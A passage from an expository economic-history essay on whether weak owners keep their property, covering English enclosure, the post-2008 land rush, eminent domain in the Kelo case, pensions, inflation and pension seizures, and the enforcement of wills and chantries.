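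A rise in land values is an imperfect test because it may also increase the owner's power. An owner with a title can borrow against the more valuable land and hire a lawyer, though a family that grazes a cow by custom has nothing to mortgage. Whatever raises prices, such as a war or a new railway, may also change politics.

### How Parliament enclosed a village

In 1750 the land in more than a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Farmers owned strips scattered across a few large open fields. Villagers could graze animals on these fields after the harvest, keep a cow or some geese on the common, cut turf for fuel and dig clay. Some had these rights because they owned land or a cottage, and some because they rented one. Others had no legal right to do these things, but nobody had ever stopped them.

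Enclosure replaced this system with compact private farms. Enclosing a whole parish required every landowner's agreement until Parliament began passing acts that overrode objectors. It passed about 200 such acts between 1700 and 1760 and about 2,000 in the next forty years. Parker (1960), in *Enclosures In The Eighteenth Century*, links the increase to farm prices, which rose from the 1760s and made the expensive procedure worthwhile.

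The procedure began with a petition to Parliament, often from one or two large landowners who had settled the main points before telling their neighbours. From 1774, petitioners had to post a notice on the church door on three Sundays in late summer. At Otmoor, near Oxford, armed crowds kept the notices off two church doors in 1814, but Parliament passed the enclosure act the following year.

Parliament also wanted evidence that the owners consented, but it measured consent by the value of their land, usually expecting the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the total value to agree. Suppose one landowner has land worth £8,000 and forty smallholders have £50 worth each. The landowner holds 80% of the value, so he can outvote all forty. The general *Inclosure Act 1836* (vLex) later required the consent of two-thirds of the interests in number as well as in value, but by then Parliament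 had passed most of its enclosure acts. The consent of cottagers who rented their homes or used the common by custom did not count.

A committee of MPs, mostly from the same county and its neighbours, then examined the bill. Great landowners who objected could usually get it changed. Smaller owners were less successful. In 1791 the Commons agreed to hear the freeholders of Holy Island, off Northumberland, but then voted 47 to 12 not to call in their lawyer. Objectors sometimes won. In 1767 the Commons rejected a bill to enclose the common of farmers around Stanwell, west of London, and the farmers celebrated by parading along Pall Mall, but Parliament later passed another bill to enclose it.

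Each act named commissioners, usually three, to divide the land. Typically the lord of the manor chose one, the owner of the tithes (a tenth of the parish's farm output) chose another, and the owners of most of the remaining land chose the third. Villagers had to submit their claims by a deadline, often in writing, which was hard for people who couldn't read and had never had to justify their right to keep a cow. The commissioners then drew a new map and gave each claimant they recognized a compact plot.

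Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) report in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* that most scholars now think there was little corruption in this process. Large owners had a reason to want it run carefully. As the Hoover Institution essay points out, they entered it without knowing how the land would be divided, and a careless commissioner might have given any of them marshland. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers support general rules for much the same reason. But this uncertainty protected only people the commissioners recognized as owners.

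People who received new plots had to pay for lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences. The cost averaged at least £12 an acre, according to an estimate that Heldring and colleagues cite, so a farmer with 20 acres would owe £240, almost five times the farm's annual income. Enclosing Barton-upon-Humber, in Lincolnshire, cost about £13,000, according to slides by Heldring and colleagues, and afterwards three families owned 63% of the parish. At Otmoor, cottagers had to pay their share of the costs before they could take possession of their plots, and they also had to put up a fence, which most could not afford. In 1819 speculators bought some of these plots for £5 each and persuaded the commissioners to combine them into a single estate.

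People who had used a common without a legal right usually got nothing when it was enclosed. Where the right belonged to a cottage, the landlord received the compensation, and the tenant could no longer keep a cow. Only about 1% of the enclosure acts passed before 1845 made any provision for the poor.

### What the commoners lost

Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, argues that common rights were worth more to working people in the eighteenth century than many historians had thought. She estimated their value from the prices at which people sold the rights or their products, or from the prices of similar goods where nobody sold either. Women and children used the commons most. When they lost access, women's economic position within the family changed, and whole families came to depend more on wages.

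According to Tan's *'The Bull is Half the Herd'* (2002), a cow alone could be worth up to half a labourer's annual wage. Tan also explains why a plot of land often failed to make up for the loss of the common. A cow gives no milk until she has had a calf, so her owner needs the use of a bull. Tan examined 867 probate inventories that listed cows, and about 90% mentioned no bull. Open-field villages required certain landowners to provide one, and in 1740 Robert Ekins was fined 13s 4d for failing to put a bull and a boar on the common. An allotment could replace the lost pasture, but it did not provide the use of a bull. At Baldon, in Oxfordshire, cottagers who still had two to four acres gave up keeping cows.

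Some supporters of enclosure counted the commoners' new dependence on wages as a benefit. A 1794 report on farming in Shropshire predicted that labourers would "work every day in the year" once they had no common to use. A family with a cow can more easily turn down a bad wage. Enclosure therefore reduced the commoners' bargaining power as well as their property, and a historian who measured their power only afterwards might mistake their weakness for a cause of enclosure rather than an effect.

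### More food, or a different division of it

The usual defence of enclosure is that it made farming more productive. To test this, Heldring and colleagues studied wheat yields around 1830 in about 3,600 parishes, of which 1,163 had enclosed by act of Parliament. The parishes that chose to enclose were different to begin with, so simply comparing their yields with the others' would be misleading. Heldring and colleagues therefore relied on the fact that some groups of MPs approved more petitions than others, which gave similar parishes different chances of enclosing.

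Heldring and colleagues found that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. It also raised inequality in landholding by 22 points on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (all holdings are equal) to 100 (one person owns all the land). The average parish was already at 74. But these estimates apply to parishes where the chance of approval determined whether enclosure happened, and those parishes had more to gain than most. For the average parish, the estimated effect on yields was more than 75% smaller, or roughly 10%.

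Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, found no gain in efficiency at all. He used details of 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had collected on tours of England in the late 1760s. The averages, in pounds per acre, were:

| | Open farms | Enclosed farms |
|---|---|---|
| Income after all costs except land | 2.16 | 1.00 |
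| Rent | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Tithes and taxes | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Left for the farmer | 1.22 | 0.24 |

The open farms look better partly because they had better land and more use of commons. After allowing for both, Allen found no clear difference in efficiency. But rent was only about a third of the surplus on open farms, and enclosure acts nearly always cancelled existing leases, so landlords could charge much more. On this account, rents rose mainly because landlords took income that had gone to their tenants, who lost it because an act of Parliament could cancel their claim to a cheap lease. These tenants were not the poorest people in the village, since the open farms averaged about 250 acres.

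Neither study is conclusive. Allen's sample had only 27 fully open farms and none on the heaviest clay, where enclosure may have helped more. Heldring and colleagues argue that comparisons like his miss the gains because many enclosed farms had been enclosed piecemeal long before and had little left to gain. Their own method depends on the assumption that a strict committee affected farming in a parish only by making enclosure less likely. The most reasonable reading seems to be that enclosure brought a modest gain in the average parish and a large one in some.

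Even if enclosure greatly increased output, people could still object to who received the gain. If a parish produces 1,000 a year, enclosure adds 100, and the commoners lose 50, the landowners could compensate the commoners in full and still be better off. E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", although he accepted that it followed rules that property owners had laid down.

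Simple schemes to provide for cottagers were possible, even if, as a defender of enclosure could argue, tracing every customary claim would have made a slow procedure slower. At Broad Somerford in Wiltshire, the act of 1806 attached half an acre to each cottage on the waste and set aside eight more acres for the villagers. The rector had insisted on this when the promoters asked him to accept land in place of his tithes. He could act as the cottagers' patron because the promoters wanted his agreement.

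People who held legal title to their land also suffered losses. The 2022 version of the study by Heldring and colleagues cites the historian J. M. Neeson, who found that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in Northamptonshire parishes that enclosed and did not change in those that didn't. In *Winners and Losers from Enclosure*, Boberg-Fazlic, Lampe and colleagues found that inequality in landholding in Denmark rose after land reform where the soil was more productive. This fits the value test, since the reform was national but land was worth more in some places.

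### The land rush after 2008

World prices of wheat and rice more than doubled between 2006 and the spring of 2008, and investors began looking for farmland abroad. The World Bank counted press reports of deals covering about 57 million hectares in less than a year, although farming had begun on only about a fifth of the projects.

In *What Drives the Global "Land Rush"?*, Arezki, Deininger and Selod (2015) examined which countries attracted these investors. They used a gravity model, which explains investment between pairs of countries by factors such as their size and the distance between them, and added measures of growing conditions and land rights. Investors favoured countries with good conditions for crops. A country's general business climate made no significant difference, but investors showed more interest in countries where land tenure was weak.

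Investors normally want secure property, but the insecurity in this finding may have been somebody else's. An earlier version by Arezki and colleagues specifies that current users had weak tenure. In much of Africa the state legally owns land that villagers hold by custom, so an investor can get a long lease from a ministry without buying anyone out. However, the study compares whole countries, and governments that keep poor land records may also be the ones that most want foreign money. It also counts interest as well as completed deals.

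Villagers could still resist when a deal was large enough. In 2008 the South Korean company Daewoo Logistics sought a 99-year lease on 1.3 million hectares in Madagascar, about half of the country's arable land. Public anger helped bring down the president in March 2009, and his successor cancelled the deal. A lease on one valley would probably not have alarmed people all over the country, as a deal this large did.

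The rush later slowed. The Land Matrix, an international database of large land deals, had recorded about 1,000 completed agricultural deals covering 26.7 million hectares by 2016. Its 2021 report put the total at about 30 million hectares, roughly the area of Italy. Many projects failed when crop prices fell, but villagers didn't always get their land back. Similarly, English commons stayed enclosed when grain prices collapsed after 1815. A brief rise in value can therefore cause a permanent loss, because only the new holder has a document.

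### Minerals under other people's land

Demand for batteries and electric power has raised the value of land that contains lithium, copper, nickel or cobalt. In 2022 John Owen and colleagues mapped 5,097 mining projects for such minerals and found that 54% were on or near Indigenous peoples' land. That figure measures communities' exposure to mining rather than their losses, because a nearby mine may take no land at all, or it may use up the water that makes the land worth having.

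A firm title to land often doesn't cover minerals, because in most countries the state owns what lies underground. Some groups have no title to the surface either. In 2023 American courts rejected several tribes' challenges to a lithium mine at Thacker Pass in Nevada. The tribes regard the land as ancestral, but the federal government owns it.

The Bafokeng of South Africa did much better. In the nineteenth century they bought farms with money many of their men had earned in the diamond mines, and missionaries held the titles for them. Prospectors found platinum on the land in the 1920s. The Bafokeng spent years fighting a mining company over royalties, won better terms in 1999, and later exchanged the royalties for a large block of the company's shares. Nearby communities that held land only by custom have generally received far less. The Bafokeng had the same kind of deed as white farmers,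 and a court may have found that deed harder to ignore, even under a government that denied them the vote.

### Compulsory purchase in a rich democracy

Rich democracies rarely take land without paying for it, but they do force people to sell. In 2000 the city of New London, Connecticut, approved a plan to replace a waterfront neighbourhood with a hotel, offices and new homes, next to a research centre that the drug company Pfizer was building. Nine owners refused to sell, including Susette Kelo, a nurse, and Wilhelmina Dery, who had lived in her house since her birth in 1918. Nobody claimed their houses were in poor condition.

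In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the city could take the houses, because economic development was a public use. The ruling left the owners protected only by what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule. If a house is worth 120 to ordinary buyers and 300 as part of a hotel site, an owner who can refuse to sell might get 200 for it. Under a liability rule, the owner gets 120, and the developer or the city keeps the rest of the gain.

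In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that people with disproportionate political influence would benefit. Justice Clarence Thomas predicted that poor communities would lose most. Dick Carpenter and John Ross tested these predictions in 2009 by studying 184 areas where governments planned to use eminent domain for private development. Minorities made up 58% of residents in these areas, compared with 45% in the surrounding communities, and 25% of residents were poor, compared with 16%.

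The study doesn't show that officials chose these areas because the residents were weak. Land is cheaper in poor areas and a new hotel adds more to its value there, which could explain the choice. Carpenter and Ross also worked for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that had represented Kelo. But the residents were at higher risk whatever the officials' motives. Many were tenants, who owned no house to be compensated for, like the cottagers whose landlords received the compensation for a lost common.

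The ruling was extremely unpopular, and more than forty states changed their laws in response. Precedent worked as the models suggest it should, because Kelo's house looked like those of millions of voters. But many of the new laws still let governments take property in areas they declare "blighted", and some define blight very loosely. Homeowners in comfortable suburbs had little reason to object to that exception.

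Publicity also helped Kelo. She settled for about $442,000 for a house appraised at $123,000 in 2000. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving New London, and the cleared land stayed empty for years.

### When the register comes before the price

Giving weak owners written titles does not always protect them. Enclosure awards were written titles, and many villagers lost their land when the awards were made. Māori lost land in a similar way through New Zealand's Native Land Court. In the United States, the Dawes Act of 1887 let the government divide reservations into individual plots and sell the "surplus" to settlers. Many of the Native Americans who received plots later sold them or lost them over unpaid taxes. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934.

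In all three countries, outsiders or large owners wanted the land before anyone drew up the register, and they heavily influenced who counted as an owner. Owners also faced costs that many couldn't afford. The Bafokeng, by contrast, bought their titles decades before anyone knew about the platinum.

Ethiopia shows that registering land early and cheaply can help protect farmers. From the late 1990s, its highland regions gave farmers certificates for more than 20 million plots, at a cost of about a dollar each. Local committees recorded the boundaries in front of the neighbours. Klaus Deininger, who also worked on the land rush study, and his colleagues found that certificates made farmers feel more secure and invest more in their land. When foreign investors arrived after 2008, most of the largest leases the government gave them were in the western lowlands, where few people had certificates.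 The lowlands also had far fewer people, so certificates may not be the only reason the highlands had fewer of these leases.

Farmers around Addis Ababa lost their land even when they held certificates. The city was growing fast, and the law let officials expropriate a farm for about ten times its annual income. The owner of a plot that earned 5,000 birr a year would get 50,000, even if a developer would pay the city ten times as much. In 2014 a plan to extend the city into the surrounding farmland set off protests across Oromia, the region around the capital. The government dropped the plan in January 2016, by which time its security forces had killed at least 140 protesters, according to Human Rights Watch.

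## Retirees: pensions, savings and votes

Retired people in rich countries are the best-known counterexample to the idea that owners need power of their own. They do little paid work and could not win a fight, yet most of them keep their houses, savings and pensions until they die. They rarely face anything like the situation of the farmers around Addis Ababa, who stopped the city's plan only by protesting at the risk of their lives.

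Retirees' pensions and savings may be safe because retirees vote, because workers expect to retire too (the life-cycle argument), or because families care about their older members. If votes matter most, old people should do better in democracies. If family concern matters most, help should go mainly to old people in need. Workers' expectation of retiring should protect retirees about equally in dictatorships and democracies, provided workers trust the arrangement to last.

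### Pensions without elections

Nearly every country has public pensions, so democracies can be compared with other governments. *Social Security in Theory and Practice (I)* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) counted 166 countries with them. Several governments that did not need old people's votes introduced early schemes, including imperial Germany in the 1880s and Lenin's Soviet Union in 1922. Among countries with similar incomes and age structures, democracies and other governments spend about the same share of national income on pensions. *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2001) found that, if anything, democracies spend less.

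Votes therefore can't fully explain pensions. They may still be part of the explanation in democracies, since a dictator could pay similar pensions for other reasons, such as moving older workers out of jobs that younger ones could do better.

Retirees can't outvote everyone else in a democracy, and the voter of median age is a working taxpayer. The economist Edgar Browning explained in 1975 why that voter might support pensions anyway. Suppose a country has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and retired people. Each worker pays 100 per period of life, and each retiree receives 200. The retired gain 200. The middle-aged pay 100 now and collect 200 later, so they gain 100. The young will pay 200 and get 200 back, so they break even, or lose slightly if they could have earned interest on the money. Two of the three groups gain, so a majority would vote for the scheme.

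But, as in the life-cycle argument, the middle-aged gain only if the next generation keeps paying. Browning assumed that people vote on a permanent scheme, so he left out the risk that worries pensioners most, which is that later voters will cut their pensions.

Retirees may also have more political influence per vote than workers do. *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 2003) presents a model in which workers divide their political effort between their age group and their occupation, while retired people put all of theirs into their age group. This could explain why many governments cut the pensions of old people who take a job, since the rule keeps them retired and focused on their age group's interests. In a 1997 Fortune poll, Washington insiders ranked the American Association of Retired Persons (now AARP) as the most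 powerful lobby in the city.

Evidence from ageing populations also suggests that political strength, rather than fear of precedent, protects retirees. If the life-cycle argument is right, workers should be more tempted to take from the old as the old become more numerous. But between 1950 and 1996, as the share of Americans over 65 grew from 8.1% to 12.8%, the share of national income that federal programmes spent on retired people rose sevenfold. The country still had about five people of working age for each person over 65, though, so the temptation was not yet strong.

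Concern for the needy poorly explains how pensions are designed. Only two of 89 countries that Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin examined took a pensioner's investment income into account when setting the pension, and in 130 of 139 countries pensions depended on past wages. A program meant to help the needy would be unlikely to give more to people who had earned more. A less generous reason to support pensions is that adult children don't want to have to provide for their parents themselves, and this reason applies in a dictatorship too.

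All of this concerns money that governments collect from workers and pay to retirees. A government can pay generous pensions and still destroy retirees' savings.

### Older voters and inflation

Inflation is the easiest way to do that, and votes seem to matter more here. *Grey power and the economy* (Vlandas, 2017) argues that older people dislike inflation more than workers do, because it erodes their savings and they have no job to lose if the government fights it. In elections between 2001 and 2016, each extra percentage point of inflation reduced the odds that a retired person would vote for a governing party by about 7%, compared with about 3% for other people. In 21 rich countries between 1960 and 2000, inflation was about 0.65 percentage points lower for each extra percentage point of the population aged over 65.

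Ageing could also affect prices without anyone voting. Evidence reviewed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) suggests that whether an ageing population raises or lowers inflation depends on how much each age group saves. Vlandas reasoned that a purely economic effect should appear under any kind of government, but when he extended the study to 175 countries, he found the link only in strong democracies. This is good evidence for the voting explanation, though many non-democracies have few old people and erratic inflation, which would make a link hard to detect.

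### Savers who lost anyway

Germany's savers could vote in the early 1920s, but inflation still ruined them. A dollar cost 4.2 marks before the First World War and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. By then, Germany's war debt of about 154 billion marks was worth 15 pfennigs in prewar money. The government's creditors lost practically everything, as did people who lived on mortgage interest or bank deposits. People who owned their houses outright still had them, but an elderly widow who had sold hers and lent out the money had nothing.

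Creditors did resist, and in November 1923 Germany's highest civil court ruled that a borrower could not pay off a mortgage in worthless marks. Savers formed associations, and a 1925 law restored about a quarter of the original value of mortgages but much less of the value of government bonds. A party that campaigned for savers won only two seats in the national parliament in 1928. Only about 6% of Germans were over 65, and the government, farmers with mortgages and indebted companies had gained from the inflation. The case fits Vlandas's account, in which the number of older voters matters, but it also shows that voting gives a small group little protection.

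After 1945, governments took from savers much more slowly. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2011) describes how governments kept interest rates low while prices rose. They capped the interest banks could pay depositors and kept savers from moving money abroad. Americans could not own gold bullion until the end of 1974. Regulators also made pension funds and other institutions hold government bonds. In 1951 a senior U.S. Treasury official, William McChesney Martin, openly called one new bond "a trick issue", designed to lock lenders in for decades.

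In the advanced economies, the interest on government debt failed to keep up with inflation in about half the years from 1945 to 1980. Governments in 12 countries saved an average of 1% to 5% of national income a year compared with paying ordinary interest rates. In Britain, the average return on government debt after inflation was −1.7% a year. At that rate, £100 invested for 35 years, with all the interest reinvested, would end up with the buying power of about £55.

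Reinhart and Sbrancia attribute more of this loss to the controls than to surprise inflation, except in the 1970s. Medieval merchants could protect themselves by taking their trade elsewhere, but the controls kept savers from doing the same with their money. Savers resisted mainly by finding ways around the rules, which became easier in the 1970s. Governments were also paying higher pensions, so many old people who lost money on their savings gained from their pensions. Retired couples with a state pension and a little in the bank probably did well in this period, while those who lived on government bonds did badly.

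### Taking pension accounts

Later, three governments took over private pension accounts outright. In 2008 Argentina moved the savings of 9.5 million people into the state system. Estimates of the total ranged from $24 billion (MercoPress, *Government hails nationalization of pension funds*, 2008) to $30 billion (PBS, *The Empty ATM*, 2008). The government said it was protecting retirees from the financial crisis, and the funds' investments had lost about 40% of their value that year. MercoPress reported that the opposition leader Elisa Carrió accused the government of trying to "loot the funds of pensioners". People demonstrated around the country, but the lower house approved the plan by 162 votes to 75 (PLANSPONSOR, *Argentina Pension Nationalism Clears Another Hurdle*), and the Senate approved it by 46 to 18.

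In late 2010, Hungary told three million people to transfer their private pension accounts to the state or lose their right to a state pension, according to Professional Pensions. The accounts held more than €10 billion, about 10% of national income according to OSW (2010), or roughly €3,500 a person. A 24-year-old law trainee told Arab News, "I don't really have a choice in this." Only 102,458 people, about 3% of account holders, kept their accounts, according to The Orange Files' *Nationalization of Private Pension Funds*.

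In February 2014 Poland made its pension funds hand over 51.5% of their assets, according to *New Legal Standards for Investment Policy of Open Pension Funds*. The Polish Ministry of Finance's *Information on the transfer of part of open pension funds' assets* put the value at 153.2 billion zlotys, mostly in Treasury securities. These securities were the state's own debt, which it no longer had to repay. Instead, it credited members with larger future state pensions. Opponents challenged the reform in Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which found it "largely legal", in the words of the trade publication IPE.

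Members' losses are hard to measure because each government gave them a promise in exchange. Someone who held a bond through a pension fund now has a claim under a formula that parliament can rewrite. *The Financial Crisis and Varieties of Pension Privatization Reversals in Eastern Europe* argues that whether governments reversed their earlier reforms depended on their level of public debt and on what the funds owned. Both affect V, the value of the prize in the taker's choice.

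Most of the account holders in Hungary and Poland were still working when the seizures took place, though the seizures are usually counted as failures to protect pensioners. Both countries had set up the accounts only in the late 1990s. People who had already retired mostly lived on state pensions, and Hungary's government said it needed the money to keep the state pension fund solvent. Current retirees therefore had little reason to object and possibly something to gain. The victims were workers, most of whom would not feel the loss for decades.

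### Pensions with and without a legal right

A state pension can be secure without being property. Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913 and paid Social Security taxes from 1936 until he retired in 1955. In 1956, the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal. Under a 1954 law, it also stopped his pension, which was $55.60 a month according to the Cato Institute.

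In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision. It held that workers have no "accrued property rights" in Social Security, because Congress needs to be able to adjust the system and had reserved the power to do so. The Constitution forbids only a cut that is completely arbitrary. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that people who pay for insurance think they are buying insurance, "not for 'flexibility and boldness.'" The Court relied on the ruling again in *Richardson v. Belcher* (1971).

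The ruling in theory exposes every American pensioner, but Congress has treated people who are already retired gently. When it raised the normal retirement age in 1983, the change applied only to people aged 45 or younger at the time, although Congress also began to tax the benefits of better-off pensioners. In Barzel and Allen's terms, retirees have a weak legal right and a strong economic one. Nestor had neither right. As a foreigner, he could not vote, and other pensioners had no reason to think that a law about deported Communists would ever apply to them.

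Michigan's constitution protected the pensions of Detroit's retired city workers, but when the city went bankrupt in 2013, a judge ruled that federal bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut them. The final plan reduced most general workers' monthly pensions by 4.5% and ended their cost-of-living increases. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pensions but lost about half of their cost-of-living increases. Some bondholders got about 74 cents on the dollar, others about 34, and creditors who had financed an earlier pension deal roughly 13. Lenders with a claim on the water system's revenue lost nothing.

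Detroit's pensioners did well partly because other people wanted to save the city's art museum. Creditors wanted the city to sell the collection. Charitable foundations, the museum's donors and the state promised about $816 million for the pension funds on condition that the art went to an independent charity, beyond creditors' reach. Bond insurers fought the plan before settling, while most of the pensioners who voted accepted it. Sympathy also helped, since the judge could see that a retired bus driver would suffer more than an insurer. But retirees lost about 90% of the value of their health benefits, which the museum deal did not cover.

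### Old people without a state

Small societies show how far care and the expectation of growing old protect old people without a state. In 1981, the anthropologists Anthony Glascock and Susan Feinman compared the treatment of old people in dozens of non-industrial societies. They distinguished old people who could still look after themselves and contribute from those who had become frail. A society might honour the first group but neglect, abandon or kill the second. They found customs that hastened the deaths of the frail in roughly half of the societies with enough information to judge.

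These people had families, and everyone in the society could expect to become frail. Expecting to grow old evidently doesn't guarantee protection, because people can accept a harsh rule for themselves as well as for their parents. The pattern fits Hume's account well, since old people often lost help when they stopped being useful. But many of these groups moved camp often or lived close to starvation, and some old people asked to die. They seldom had wealth that anyone stood to gain, so the evidence is more about the burden of keeping them alive than about whether their property was secure. Ethnographers also often relied on what people told them about past customs.

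From the Middle Ages onwards, many old farmers in Europe handed the farm to an heir in return for food and lodging for life. Once the heir had the land, the parents had nothing left to bargain with if he broke his promise, so many families made formal agreements. In 1294 Elyas de Bretendon of Cranfield, in Bedfordshire, gave up his land to his son John, and the manor court recorded that John would feed Elyas and his wife Christina in the family house. If they quarrelled and could not live together, John would have to give them a separate house and a fixed supply of grain every year.

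English parents who handed over their land in return for support could sue in the manor court if the food stopped, and sometimes took the land back. In parts of Germany, Austria and Scandinavia, the duty to support the old couple attached to the farm itself, so even a stranger who bought it had to feed them. Some old people in England made these contracts with unrelated neighbours. The contracts let owners use their bargaining power while they still had it to secure support for later, as long as a court would enforce the terms. Old labourers who had never held land had nothing to offer an heir and depended on relatives, charity or poor relief.

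## Heirs, and why the living enforce the wishes of the dead

An old farmer who had handed over his land could still go to court if his heir stopped feeding him. A dead owner can't sue, vote, work or take revenge, so P, the loss the owner can impose on a taker, is zero. Yet courts will give a dead owner's house to the person named in the will, even if the owner signed it decades ago.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that owners don't need power of their own, because the house goes to a living person who wants it and can hire a lawyer. Wishes that no living person gains by carrying out are better evidence.

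### How much the dead can decide

Testamentary freedom is the right of owners to choose who gets their property after they die. Hirsch and Wang (1992), in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*, distinguish it from the freedom to leave an inheritance at all. A government can let people choose their heirs and still tax estates heavily, or it can leave estates untaxed and fix the heirs by law.

English owners gained the freedom to choose their heirs slowly. The eighteenth-century jurist Blackstone explains in *Blackstone on Property* that a man with a wife and children could once leave only a third of his movable goods to anyone else, and that owners generally could not leave land by will until the reign of Henry VIII. Many countries still reserve a forced share for the family. In France, a parent with one child can leave only half the estate to anyone else, and a parent with three or more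 children only a quarter. Most American states guarantee a share to a widow or widower but let parents disinherit their adult children.

The rule against perpetuities limits how long an owner can control property after death. *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach 2005) explains that a gift is valid only if it is certain to take final effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the owner made it. Suppose a woman leaves a farm to her son for life and then to those of his children who reach 21. The gift is valid, because all his children will reach 21 or die within 21 years of his death. A gift to her first descendant to become a doctor is void, because it might be 300 years before any descendant becomes one.

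Charitable gifts can last forever, but courts can redirect them if the original purpose becomes impossible or pointless. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. After slavery ended, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in 1867 that the money should go to helping freed slaves in the South. Jackson had also left money to campaign for women's rights. The court held that trying to change the law was not a charitable purpose, so his heirs got that money.

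### Why anyone obeys a will

Blackstone thought ownership naturally ended at death, so the property would belong to the next person who took it. In his view, societies created wills and inheritance because a scramble for every estate would cause "endless disturbances". This explains why a society needs some rule about estates, but not why the rule should follow the owner's wishes. Giving everything to the eldest child, or to the king, would prevent a scramble just as well.

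Heirs have a financial reason to defend a will. Suppose a woman leaves a £300,000 house to her two children in a country with 30 million taxpayers. If the government took the house, each child would lose £150,000 and each taxpayer would gain a penny, so the children would fight much harder than the taxpayers. If she had left the house to a friend instead, her children would want it as much as the friend did. Heirs' self-interest therefore helps explain why estates stay in private hands, but it doesn't explain why courts would enforce the will and give the house to the friend.

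Living owners might want courts to enforce other people's wills so that later courts will enforce theirs. Nearly everyone who owns something can expect to leave it behind, so this is another version of the life-cycle argument about pensions. Hirsch and Wang doubt that the argument is very strong. People can want courts to carry out their own wills without wanting them to carry out a stranger's. Someone who plans to leave everything to a spouse and children loses nothing if courts refuse to enforce eccentric wills.

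Wills may also encourage useful behaviour. People may save more if they can choose who gets the money, and a parent who can change a will can reward children who help. But Hirsch and Wang point out that people also build up wealth for prestige, for power and out of habit, and that children who expect an inheritance may work less. Poor families also look after their old people, with no inheritance to hope for. The effects on saving and care could therefore be small.

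Some people feel bound to do what the dead asked. Adam Smith, whom Hirsch and Wang quote, thought that we enjoy carrying out a friend's last request and would hate to see others ignore our own. He also thought this respect wore off within a few years, and often within months.

Most of these reasons fail when the heirs are not yet born. Unborn people can't look after the owner in old age, and an owner can't know what they will need. By the time they inherit, nobody who loved the owner will still be alive. Hirsch and Wang conclude that only the encouragement to save still applies.

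Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, that the dead have no rights. He wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it and take what it yields. In his view, an heir inherits only because society's laws allow it. He calculated from a table of deaths that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that a nation's debts, laws and constitution should expire after that time. He applied the same principle to land that earlier generations had given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. Two months later, France's National Assembly put the Church's property at the nation's disposal.

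Madison replied, in a passage quoted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, that the living benefit from improvements the dead made and can repay them only by carrying out their wishes. This is a moral reason, so in the taker's choice it belongs to C, the taker's own reluctance. The dead can't retaliate for a broken promise by undoing their improvements, such as the draining of a marsh. Old public debts are safer than old wishes because the creditors are alive and may refuse to lend again.

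### Wishes that benefit nobody living

Louise Johnston of St. Louis left instructions for her executor to tear down her house and sell the land. The house was worth about $40,000, but selling the land would have left the estate only about $650 after demolition costs. Nobody living would have gained from the demolition, and the people due to inherit the rest of her estate would have lost more than $39,000. Her neighbours sued, and in 1975 a Missouri appeals court stopped the demolition.

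The playwright George Bernard Shaw, who died in 1950, left money to develop a new English alphabet with at least 40 letters. In 1957 an English judge held that the gift was invalid because its purpose wasn't charitable and it had no beneficiary who could go to court to enforce it. The British Museum, the Royal Academy of Dramatic Art and the National Gallery of Ireland stood to inherit the money instead. They agreed to a settlement that put £8,300 towards the alphabet and shared the rest, including royalties from the musical *My Fair Lady*.

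A charitable purpose has a defender, usually the state's attorney general, but attorneys general also have living voters to consider. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave control of his company to a trust that supports a school for needy children. In 2002 the trustees considered selling the company so that the school's money would no longer depend on one business. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to block the sale because it might harm the town where the company employed thousands of people, and the trustees dropped the plan.

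### Monasteries and chantries

For centuries, English landowners gave land to monasteries in return for prayers for their souls. Others founded chantries, endowments that paid a priest to say masses for the founder, often forever. By the 1530s England and Wales had more than 800 religious houses, and their combined income was larger than the Crown's ordinary revenue.

Henry VIII closed all the monasteries between 1536 and 1540. He kept some of the land, gave some away and sold much of the rest, largely to pay for wars. In 1536 about 30,000 rebels in the north demanded, among other things, that he restore the monasteries, and he later executed the rebels' leaders. But most landowners had little reason to think he would take their own estates next, and many of them bought monastic land.

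Parliament also protected living people's claims. Its 1539 act confirmed the seizure of monastic property, which past landowners had given for prayers. The act preserved leases and annuities that outsiders held on this property, but excluded claims by the founders' heirs. In 1540 the same Parliament strengthened landowners' power to provide for their families by giving them the right to leave most of their land by will, which some of the rebels had wanted.

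The Chantries Act followed in 1547, under Edward VI. His Protestant ministers rejected the belief that prayers could help the dead, and the Crown took the endowments of more than 2,000 chantries and similar foundations. The founders' descendants did not reliably defend these endowments. According to an act of 1545, some of them were already taking chantry land back for themselves.

The act also threatened the property of religious guilds, which in some towns paid for useful things such as harbour repairs. The members of Parliament for Coventry and Lynn led the opposition to this part of the bill, but dropped their objections after the government promised to give the two towns their guild lands back. Founders who had asked only for masses had nobody in Parliament to make such a bargain for them.

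Catholic rulers did similar things, which suggests that power mattered in these seizures, and not only the Protestant belief that ending the masses harmed nobody. In the 1780s Joseph II of Austria closed about 700 monasteries, mainly those devoted to prayer, and spared many that taught children or nursed the sick. When Mary I restored Catholicism in England in the 1550s, the buyers of monastic land insisted on keeping it, and Parliament accepted the pope's authority again only after his representative had agreed that they could.

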